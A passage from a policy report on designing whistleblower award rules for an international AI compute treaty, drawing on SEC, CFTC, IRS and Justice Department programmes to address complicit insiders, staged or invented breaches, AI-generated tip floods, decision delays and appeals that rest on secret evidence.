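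Even where a country has the power to penalise a project's owner, the project may be worth more to the owner than anything the country could take away. UBS could give up its undeclared business and continue operating as a bank, but a government that expected its project to determine the balance of military power might accept years of economic sanctions to protect it.

The other problem is delay. UBS handed over its first names about 20 months after Birkenfeld's first meeting with prosecutors, and agreed to hand over the rest six months later. The accounts were still valuable evidence then because unpaid tax remains due. But the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about three days, so members would need to agree in advance which supplies and markets they would cut off, and how soon after an engineer's report.

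## Participants, excluded claimants and staged breaches

An engineer who can report a hidden cluster within three days has probably been helping to run it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, at least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and 20–33% were complicit in the wrongdoing. The share of participants (whistleblowers who took part in the violation they report) would be much higher in a secret AI project, because every engineer, technician and purchasing clerk at an undeclared data centre contributes to the breach by doing their job. By contrast, a nurse at a hospital that cheats Medicare can learn about the fraud without contributing to it, because the hospital also treats patients lawfully.

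A programme that refused to pay anyone who took part in a breach would lose nearly everyone with useful evidence, but paying all participants would include paying the official who ordered the breach.

### How the US programmes treat participants

All four US programmes can pay participants, but they treat people who planned the violation more harshly.

| Programme | Took part but did not plan it | Planned it | Convicted over it |
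|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Lower percentage, but at least 10% | Some sanctions do not count towards the award | No award |
| CFTC | Lower percentage, but at least 10% | Similar to the SEC, but only for the principal planner | No award |
| IRS | Lower percentage, but normally at least 15% | Award cut by up to 100% | No award if the conviction arises from planning and initiating the violation |
| False Claims Act | Usual share | Court can cut the share as far as it sees fit | Dismissed from the suit, with no share |

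When setting a participant's award, the SEC considers their role, seniority and training, and whether they acted deliberately or profited, according to eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC cut four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or benefited from it. It granted awards to 48 people that year, so such cuts are fairly uncommon, though some participants may never have applied.

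Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-16 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, when the SEC calculates an award, it excludes any sanction on the whistleblower and any sanction on an organisation whose liability rests substantially on what the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. Suppose a finance director plans a fraud for which the company pays $20 million, and a bank pays $5 million for its own separate misconduct. The director can receive 10–30% of the bank's $5 million, or $500,000–$1.5 million, but nothing from the company's $20 million.

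The CFTC's version covers only conduct that the whistleblower "principally" directed, planned or initiated, according to FindLaw's *§ 17.165.17 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*. A minor co-planner could therefore still receive an award.

Under its staff manual, *25.2.2 Whistleblower Awards* (2024), the IRS reduces the award of a whistleblower who helped plan the scheme, took steps to start it, and knew or had reason to know that it could break tax law. The cut is up to 33% of the award for a moderate role, 34–66% for a significant one and 67–100% for a primary one. A junior employee acting under a senior employee's direction and control does not count as having initiated the scheme.

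When the IRS wrote these rules in 2014, some commenters wanted it to penalise only the "principal architect" of a scheme, as courts do under the False Claims Act. They feared that a broader test would deter insiders from reporting. The IRS replied that a scheme can have several planners, and that a sliding scale would still give them a reason to report.

Programmes treat convicted claimants differently. The SEC excludes anyone convicted of a crime related to the case, so it would probably have paid Birkenfeld nothing. The IRS could pay him because it excludes convicted claimants only if they were convicted for planning and initiating the scheme.

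An award doesn't protect the recipient from prosecution either. Under *§ 17.240.21F–15 No amnesty*, as published by FindLaw, the SEC can take action against a whistleblower for their own conduct, although it considers their cooperation. The Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges.

### Should people profit from a breach they helped commit?

The best argument for paying participants is that they have the best evidence. An electrician can reveal where a data centre is, but the manager who signed its false declaration can explain who ordered the deception and how the staff evaded the monitoring equipment.

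Awards also make participants distrust each other. American prosecutors exploit this distrust in price-fixing cases by offering immunity to the first company that exposes the cartel. Suppose ten engineers know about a secret project, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in the next year, independently of the others. If one of them waits a year, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine reports first. The engineer who waited could then lose the award and face prosecution.

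The moral objection to giving participants awards is that they would be paid twice, once for building an illegal project and again for exposing it. Awards might also make it easier to recruit staff, because an engineer with doubts could join for the salary, knowing that he could later report the project and claim an award. That risk seems small compared with the benefit, since the project's leaders would have to worry that any new recruit might report them.

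Paid participants also make weaker witnesses. A defence lawyer can argue that they lied to shift the blame and collect the money, and this argument is more convincing if the award depends on the size of the fine. A scheduled award avoids much of the problem. If the programme pays once inspectors have counted the chips, the engineer has no financial stake in a later trial, and the chips are the main evidence.

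### Grading engineers, managers and officials

The SEC's rule for planners would not work for a secret state project, because there would be no fine to leave out of the calculation. The IRS scale adapts better because it can reduce a scheduled award of any size. The table applies a version of this scale to a $10 million award.

| Role in the breach | Reduction | Award | Treatment by prosecutors |
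|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, technician or clerk following orders | None | $10 million | Immunity for the breach |
| Manager who helped plan part of it | 0–33% | $6.7–10 million | Immunity if they report before inspectors know |
| Director who proposed the project or designed its concealment | 34–66% | $3.4–6.6 million | Lighter sentence |
| Official or executive who ordered the breach | 100% | Nothing | Possible lighter sentence, and asylum |

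An official who can order a breach gets no award, because he could order one just to report it and collect the money. This exclusion will lose some excellent evidence. But an official who turns against a prohibited project probably needs a safe country more than money, and the treaty can still offer that.

Job titles will sometimes mislead the panel that decides awards. A junior researcher may have designed the whole training run, while a laboratory director may have just signed whatever the security services provided. The panel should ask who made the decisions and whether the claimant could safely have refused to take part.

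The panel also needs to decide for itself whether a claimant is guilty. If a conviction automatically cancelled the award, the accused state could deny an engineer the award by quickly convicting them. The programme should disregard any conviction from that state's courts.

Immunity has to come from each country's implementing law, because a treaty body can't stop a national prosecutor. It should cover only the breach and the disclosure, so an engineer who also stole money from the project could still go to prison for the theft.

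### Auditors, lawyers and inspectors

The SEC restricts awards for some people because finding or handling violations is already their job. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, information does not normally qualify if a compliance officer, internal auditor or outside investigator obtained it through that work. The same applies to directors who learn of an allegation from someone else or through the company's reporting system. The rule gives companies a chance to fix problems, and it stops a compliance officer from ignoring a warning and then claiming an award for reporting it.

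These people can still claim an award if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also do so once 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior legal or compliance staff, its audit committee or their own supervisor.

An AI agreement would need faster exceptions, because the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could finish an illegal training run in three days. Compliance staff should be able to report at once when a run is under way or about to start, or when someone is moving chips to hide them. The injury exception should also cover danger to the public, since an illegal model might make investors a lot of money rather than injure them. Staff on a secret state project should not have to report internally, because telling a supervisor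 would only alert the violator.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* suggests that auditors may need smaller rewards because they already have incentives to find violations. This is reasonable for auditors whom the treaty body pays, but much less convincing for internal auditors, whom the company pays.

**Lawyers** are a harder case, and none of the SEC's three exceptions covers them. The SEC excludes information lawyers learn from confidential communications with clients, unless professional rules permit disclosure. A developer that can't trust its lawyer may not ask whether a planned run is legal, so a general right to collect awards for reporting clients' secrets would probably cause more breaches than it exposed. Many American states let lawyers reveal confidences to prevent death or serious injury. An implementing law could extend that permission to illegal training runs and protect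 the income of lawyers who report them, without offering them an award.

Treaty inspectors, like a country's own AI inspectors, should not receive awards. The SEC also excludes the spouses, parents, children, siblings and housemates of its staff, according to eCFR, and a treaty body should do the same. But an inspector whose superiors suppress a finding under political pressure has a much stronger claim to help, and should be able to take the finding straight to the expert panel, with legal protection and replacement pay.

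Under the SEC's definition, a report is not voluntary if the whistleblower already had a legal duty to make it to the SEC. If an implementing law copied this definition and also required every engineer to report breaches, as suggested earlier, that duty could disqualify them all from awards. The law would have to state that reports made under this duty still count as voluntary.

The False Claims Act has another unhelpful exclusion, which bars members of the armed forces from bringing a qui tam suit against another member over that person's military service. A bounty law that copied it would prevent an officer at a military laboratory from suing the commander who ran the laboratory.

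### Waiting for the breach to grow

In fiscal year 2025, the SEC cut whistleblower awards eight times for unreasonable delay and four times for culpability. When it judges a delay, the SEC considers whether the whistleblower knew the facts but did nothing, whether they reported only after hearing about an investigation, and whether they had a legitimate reason to wait.

These cuts are too small to stop an engineer from waiting while a hidden cluster grows from 1,000 chips to 10,000. If the fine grows tenfold and the SEC cuts the award from 30% to its 10% minimum, the engineer still earns more than three times as much by waiting than by reporting immediately. Competition from colleagues doesn't remove this incentive either. With a 37% chance that someone else reports first, waiting for a tenfold award is worth 6.3 times as much on average, before any cut.

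A better rule would base the award on the size of the breach when the engineer could first have reported it safely. If the cluster had 1,000 chips then, the panel would pay the engineer for 1,000, however many arrived later. The date will often be uncertain, but the panel can use employment records and ask when the engineer last travelled abroad. Waiting for a chance to get family out of the country is a legitimate reason for delay.

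Delay alone should never reduce the award to zero, because someone who has waited too long still needs a reason to report.

### When staging a breach would pay

Awards could also encourage people to create violations. Grunewald replies that this rarely makes financial sense. If two conspirators stage an export violation with a $10 million penalty, they pay the full penalty and get back only $1–3 million.

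His argument works when the award is a percentage of a fine that the conspirators themselves pay. The table shows whether it also holds for a fixed $10 million award for exposing an undeclared cluster, assuming that any fine falls on a shell company with no money.

| Award | How they stage the breach | Cost to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% of a $10 million fine | Their own company breaks the law and pays | $10 million | Lose $7–9 million |
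| Fixed $10 million | They buy $5 million of chips and lose them to inspectors | $5 million | Gain $5 million |
| Fixed $10 million | They lease 1,000 chips for a month at $2 an hour each | $1.4 million | Gain $8.6 million |
| Fixed $10 million | An official builds a $300 million cluster with public money | Nothing | Gain $10 million |

Capping the award at half of the owner's loss, as suggested earlier, would make buying the chips unprofitable. The award would fall to $2.5 million, half of what the conspirators had spent, so they would lose $2.5 million. But the cap would not make using the leased chips or the official's cluster unprofitable, because somebody else bears the loss. For the leased chips, the cap would be $15 million, half their value, which is more than the award.

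A corrupt purchasing manager is more likely to stage a breach than a senior official is. Few ministers would risk a death sentence for $10 million, but a purchasing manager might order a few hundred unnecessary chips and have a cousin report them to collect the award.

An award programme has to find out who set up a reported breach. It should not pay anyone who planned the breach or worked with the planners. It could also hold back half of the award for a year while investigators trace the leases and purchase orders. An honest engineer would dislike the wait but would receive the first $5 million without delay.

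Grunewald recognises that a whistleblower could profit by causing an employer to break the rules. He considers this extremely unlikely and knows of no example in other successful programmes. Causing a violation might be easier in AI, though. If a developer plans a legal run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 chips, an engineer could take it past the 10²⁴ limit by letting it continue for about seven extra hours, costing the employer roughly $140,000. Under the SEC's rule for whistleblowers who planned the violation, the employer's fine would not count towards that engineer's award. An AI programme should go further and pay very little for any run that only just exceeds the limit.

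### The Munich plutonium sting

A sting operation in Germany showed how an offer of money can draw out an illegal supply. In 1994 an undercover Bavarian police officer posed as a plutonium buyer in a deal involving an informant for Germany's foreign intelligence service. The price discussed was reportedly about $276 million for four kilograms. In July the sellers provided a sample containing a fraction of a gram. On 10 August police arrested a Colombian, Justiniano Torres, at Munich airport after he arrived on a passenger flight from Moscow. His luggage contained about 363 grams of plutonium.

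The government at first presented the seizure as a triumph. The following year *Der Spiegel* reported that the intelligence service had largely engineered the deal, and parliament opened an inquiry. No genuine buyer was ever found. A court convicted Torres and two Spanish accomplices but gave them lighter sentences because of the authorities' role.

The sting did uncover real plutonium that had escaped its owner's control. But without the offer, the plutonium might never have been on a passenger plane. It is also unclear whether the thieves already had it or went looking for it because someone seemed willing to pay.

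Paying for information is considerably safer than paying for plutonium. An AI programme could lose this advantage if it paid for smuggled chips as proof, because dealers might then buy chips, remove them from the official records and deliver them for the award. The programme can accept a few chips as evidence, but it should pay the same for a photograph of their serial numbers and never advertise a price per chip. Police may still want to pose as buyers to catch resellers, but their paid informants should not be able to claim awards for the resulting deals.

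### Inventing a breach

The SEC can permanently bar anyone who lies to it or submits three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal year 2025. A bar works against repeat filers but is a weak deterrent to a forger who needs to succeed only once to collect $10 million.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* argues that how often false reports succeed matters, not how many arrive. That is mostly right for a regulator with plenty of investigators. But MIRI's draft lets a country refuse challenge inspections after the first 20 in a year, so ten convincing forgeries could use up half of the inspections it has to accept. A rival country's intelligence service might also send false tips to get inspectors into a military base, and wouldn't care about the award.

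A claimant who forges evidence gets nothing if an inspection finds no chips. Someone could plant 17 chips in a competitor's warehouse for about $500,000, but investigators might use the serial numbers to trace the chips to the buyer.

The greatest danger comes when a state refuses an inspection and the panel has to rely on other proof, because a claimant could then win $10 million with forged purchase records and photographs. The panel should require at least one piece of evidence that the claimant did not supply and could not have altered, such as satellite images or a chipmaker's sales records.

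## Delays, discretion and denials in deciding claims

Even an engineer with genuine evidence has to wait for a decision on the claim. The SEC's rules give whistleblowers 90 days to apply for an award and 30 days to appeal against a refusal, but set hardly any deadlines for the SEC. The IRS has taken more than ten years on average to pay its larger awards.

### Where an SEC claim loses time

In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the SEC (2024) said that one office sorts every tip and complaint the agency receives, more than 40,000 in fiscal year 2023. The office had 22 lawyers in April 2024, which works out at about seven tips per lawyer every working day. Investigators follow up the promising tips and often take years to win sanctions large enough for an award.

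The SEC then posts its notice and the 90 days begin. The whistleblower office, which has 16 lawyers, asks the investigators for written statements about what each claimant contributed, then drafts a recommendation. Lawyers in two other offices review every recommendation to pay but only some recommendations to refuse, so paying a claimant can take more work than turning one down.

A small group of enforcement staff issues the preliminary determination. A refusal becomes final unless the claimant asks for reconsideration, and that request goes back to the same group. The commissioners then have 30 days to call for a review, and if none does, the decision becomes final. This last rule is worth copying, because a commissioner can't hold up an award just by ignoring it.

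Law Journal Newsletters (2016) calculated that awards took an average of 128 days to go from preliminary determination to final order, ranging from 25 to 338 days. The earlier steps seem to have taken much longer. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022), an inspector general's audit found that whistleblowers waited more than a year on average for a final decision, even after their information had led to a successful case. Before late 2019, the average wait was nearly four years.

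Figures in the SEC's letter suggest that the backlog then grew again.

| Fiscal year | Cases newly open to claims | Final orders | Orders granting an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 148 | 315 | 114 |
| 2022 | 149 | 254 | 103 |
| 2023 | 201 | 214 | 68 |

New cases rose by 36% over these years while final orders fell by 32%. In the first seven months of fiscal year 2024, the SEC issued only 71 final orders.

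Whistleblowers often hear nothing while they wait. In the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips*, the lawyer Jason Zuckerman suggests letting enforcement staff give them more updates. A bounty programme for an AI agreement could do this cheaply by showing a claim's status to anyone who enters the claim's secret code, but it should not reveal planned inspections, in case the accused state has obtained the code.

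The SEC also penalises claimants for reporting late, but its rules do not raise an award when the SEC is slow to decide. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026) describes a July order granting about $3.5 million, less than it might have been because the claimant had waited at least 27 months to report. A treaty programme could pay interest on awards when it misses a deadline for deciding them. At 5%, a late decision on a $10 million award would cost the programme $500,000 a year.

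### What the award and denial figures mean

In fiscal year 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused 275. These figures don't give a success rate, because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, most tips never lead to a large enough sanction, and the people who won awards had usually reported years earlier. The whistleblower office handles a few hundred claims a year. In fiscal year 2024, for example, the SEC received 396 applications for awards and 49 requests for reconsideration.

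Of the 323 people who received a final decision in fiscal year 2025, 15% won an award. That figure probably understates the chances of someone with good evidence, because people can apply for an award in any case the SEC posts, even if they contributed nothing to it.

The SEC denies claims when the information was not provided voluntarily, was not original or was not useful. It also denies claims from people who did not submit their information in the way the law requires.

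Denials have become more common. Law360's *Evaluating the SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025) found that denials made up 58% of final orders in 2022, 75% in 2023, 67% in 2024 and 83% in 2025 up to 4 September. It suggests that the SEC may be applying the rules more strictly or discouraging frivolous claims. In May 2025, for instance, the SEC denied an award to joint claimants who had given their information to the press first, and declined to make an exception. Under that approach, an engineer who contacts a journalist first, perhaps because that seems safer than going to an official, would lose an award.

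In the first quarter of the next fiscal year, the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But on 7 April it granted one person more than $50 million, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports. By the end of the fiscal year it had granted more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

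Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, had counted 27 recipients and $88 million in awards by 10 August. If that count is comparable with the full-year count, the SEC granted more than half of the year's awards in the last seven weeks. An engineer who judged the programme by the first quarter, or even by early August, would have been much too pessimistic about it.

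Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating, because only large awards persuade senior executives to report. Wang's headline overstates the decline, since $88 million shared among 27 people averages $3.3 million each, well above the previous year's average of $1.25 million. But the typical award was small, as fourteen people received less than $500,000 each and three received nearly 90% of the money.

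Sean McKessy, who was the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now also represents whistleblowers, was more hopeful. He pointed out in Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) that staff had recommended awards in 82 preliminary determinations. He was largely right about the rest of 2026. The longer outlook is less encouraging because the SEC is bringing fewer cases that could lead to awards. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), its enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026, and the money it won fell to about $1.1 billion.

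Discretion can also work in a claimant's favour. The Los Angeles Times reports that the SEC awarded $14 million to Carson Block, a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), although its staff had found that he didn't qualify as a whistleblower. An appeals court criticised the decision, but the public can't read the ruling because the SEC did not oppose a request to seal it.

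### The award that bankruptcy wiped out

Life Partners, a Texas company, sold investors stakes in other people's life insurance policies. John McPherson, an outside analyst and investor, and John Barr, a victim, separately exposed the company's $1 billion fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times, they spent years helping the SEC win judgments worth many millions of dollars. The company then went bankrupt.

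The bankruptcy court eventually returned about $1 billion to investors. In March 2023 the SEC approved awards for both men but decided they had no right to a share of that money, because it came through the bankruptcy rather than the SEC's own case. Their percentage therefore applied to almost no money. They appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against them in 2024.

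An award of ten per cent of the money returned would have been $100 million. The SEC could have paid it without taking anything from the investors, since its award fund is separate from the money it returns to victims. Kohn argues that a fraud large enough to bankrupt a company is exactly the kind whistleblowers should expose.

An AI developer could fail in the same way after losing its chips and customers. An implementing law should include money recovered through bankruptcy when calculating the award, whichever court collects it. The guaranteed minimum award suggested earlier would cover cases where creditors recover almost nothing.

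### What the IRS takes ten years to do

According to the IRS's annual reports for the early 2020s, mandatory awards took more than ten years on average from claim to payment. The SEC's wait of more than a year isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the stage after a successful case, whereas the IRS counts from the tip.

The IRS spends most of the time on a whistleblower's claim dealing with the taxpayer. It has to audit the return, defend its findings if the taxpayer appeals, and collect the money. The taxpayer then usually has two years to ask for a refund, and the IRS normally waits for that period to end before it pays the whistleblower. This wait makes sense when the award is a share of the tax, but a scheduled award would make it unnecessary, because no refund could change the amount due.

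Courts offer limited help after a refusal. An appeals court can overturn an SEC decision that is arbitrary, breaks the law or rests on too little evidence, but it can't decide the claim afresh. The Tax Court applies a similar test to IRS award decisions. In *Kasper v. Commissioner* (2018), it held that it would normally look only at the IRS's file and ask whether the agency had abused its discretion.

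Whistleblowers have even less protection when the IRS never pursues their tips. In *Li v. Commissioner* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the Tax Court can't hear an appeal when the IRS rejected a tip without taking action against the taxpayer. This gap would matter far more under an AI agreement, because a government that wanted to protect a national laboratory could ignore the tip.

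### Paying part of the award early

On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that pays whistleblowers $10,000–30,000 when their information leads to criminal charges. They can still receive a larger award later if the case ends in a big penalty or forfeiture. The department argues that people are more likely to report promptly if they have a better idea of how much they will receive and when.

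Under the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the information must be original, truthful and in writing, and must concern health-care fraud or fraud against federal benefit programmes. The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, cooperate fully and not have actively participated in the fraud. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) puts the programme's size at $25 million. If all of it went on awards, it would fund between 833 and 2,500.

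The payments are early only compared with those of other programmes. Edward Baker (2026), in *The Joker's Wild*, points out that the department pays after it unseals the charges, so a long secret investigation still means a long wait. He also argues that the programme largely duplicates existing ones, including the department's own 2024 pilot for reports of corporate crime. That pilot is much slower, however, because the Justice Department's guidance requires a forfeiture of more than $1 million before anyone can receive an award.

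Neither programme guarantees payment. JD Supra notes that the 2024 pilot leaves awards to the department's "sole discretion". EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026) reports that payments under the new programme are also discretionary, although President Trump had described an uncapped payment of 1%. Someone who reported because of what the president said could be badly disappointed. A treaty body should publish one set of terms and honour any more generous promise its officials make.

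For an AI engineer on the median salary in the earlier example, $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay. It would mean more to an electrician, but the exclusion of active participants could rule out both if they had helped to build an illegal data centre. Making awards depend on criminal charges also wouldn't work for a state project, because the state won't bring charges over its own project.

The principle still applies well to a treaty programme. The replacement pay suggested earlier could start as soon as the programme finds a tip credible, and the first half of the scheduled award could follow once inspectors or the panel confirm the breach. Long waits would then do less to push up the award needed.

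### Thousands of tips written by AI

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. In July 2026 GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, split its bug bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private schemes normally accept reports only from invited researchers, so staff can spend more time on reports from people with a good record.

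An AI award programme would have more trouble judging claims, because a report of a secret data centre is harder to check than a report of a software flaw, which engineers can often test by running the code. The programme's best informants will also usually be sending their first and only tip, so they will have no track record.

Suppose a treaty body receives 50,000 false tips and ten true ones in a year. A good screening system passes nine of the true tips and only 1% of the false ones, leaving staff with 509 tips, of which fewer than 2% are true. If checking each tip against satellite images and chipmakers' sales records takes two working days, the body needs about 1,000 days of work, or roughly five full-time staff. It can afford those staff, but it can't send inspectors to 509 sites when a country can refuse any challenge inspection after the first 20.

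AI also makes it easy to submit guesses in bulk. A claimant could list 10,000 large buildings with heavy power connections, report each as a secret data centre and wait for one guess to be right. A programme that paid $10 million to the first person to name a site would encourage this, because claimants would lose nothing by guessing wrong. It should pay only for tips containing at least one accurate detail that the public could not have known, such as a chip's serial number or the layout of a server room.

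**A refundable deposit** would discourage guessing, although no deposit would deter a rival intelligence service. At $1,000 a site, a claimant who guessed 10,000 sites would have to put up $10 million and would lose nearly all of it. An honest engineer would pay once and get the money back. But the payment could reveal the engineer's identity to a bank, and even $1,000 might deter a security guard. The programme could waive the deposit for anyone whose tip includes a serial number that matches a chipmaker's records.

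**Identity checks** would stop one person from posing as many, but would scare off the people most at risk. Checking identity only before payment, as suggested earlier, would mostly avoid that problem. The programme could also run two queues, much as GitHub now has two schemes, and send tips with checkable inside evidence to the faster one.

Banning people works poorly when they can report anonymously under a new name. A ban should stop someone from receiving awards but not from sending tips, because a person who has lied before may still know where a data centre is. The programme should also allow AI-written tips, since an engineer might use AI to translate a report or disguise a writing style that colleagues would recognise.

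### Deciding claims when the evidence is secret

The SEC publishes its final orders with names and other details blacked out. A treaty panel often couldn't publish even a redacted order, since its evidence might include one member's satellite images and another's intercepted messages. An engineer who was refused an award would struggle to challenge the decision without knowing what it was based on.

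British courts deal with a similar problem by using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence and represent a person who isn't allowed to see it. An AI programme could give every rejected claimant such an advocate. The panel would write full reasons for the advocate and a shorter version for the claimant. A separate group of reviewers would hear the appeal, unlike at the SEC, where the group that refused a claim also reconsiders it. They should be able to examine the evidence afresh and order the panel to assess a tip that staff had ignored.

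Secrecy also makes it easier for governments to conceal a breach. Suppose an engineer's tip reveals a hidden Chinese cluster just as the United States and China are about to sign a trade deal. China quietly moves the chips into a monitored facility, and both governments prefer to say nothing. The agreement has worked, but the engineer gets no award because no inspector has confirmed the breach.

The award rules should treat such a move as confirmation if the engineer had already reported the chips. Members would have to tell the panel about any private settlement that followed a tip, and the panel could pay the engineer without announcing the breach. Two governments might hide a settlement from the panel, so the panel also needs its own access to satellite images and chip sales records.

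The United Nations has a precedent for limiting what governments can block. It keeps a list of people under economic sanctions for links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and an independent ombudsperson reviews their requests to be removed. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep them on it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council. One friendly government on the committee can therefore stop it from overruling the recommendation, although the Security Council can still do so. An award panel's decisions should be harder to overturn, with no appeal to any political body.

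The table shows suggested deadlines for an example scheduled award of $10 million. Each deadline has a consequence if officials miss it.

| Decision | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tip credible? | 24 hours for a training run in progress, otherwise 14 days | The panel takes over the tip |
| Should the programme cover lost pay and legal costs? | 30 days after it finds the tip credible | Payments begin |
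| Does the claimant qualify for the first $5 million? | 60 days after confirmation of the breach | The money becomes due |
| Is there evidence that somebody staged the breach? | One year after the first payment | The other $5 million becomes due |
| Should the panel refuse the claim? | 180 days after the claim | The appeal reviewers decide |
| Should an appeal succeed? | 90 days | Support for living and legal costs continues |

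The first $5 million should be automatic once it is established that the tip arrived before the inspection or settlement, that it contained an accurate detail that was not public, and that the breach was real. The panel would need discretion over harder questions, such as how much a manager helped plan the breach, how several claimants should share an award, and whether especially valuable information deserves more than the minimum. It should have to give written reasons for any reduction.

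Automatic payment will occasionally reward someone who later turns out to have staged the breach. The programme can try to recover the first $5 million, though it may never find the money. This is a real drawback, but a panel with unlimited time to rule out every suspicion could delay a decision indefinitely to avoid embarrassing a government.
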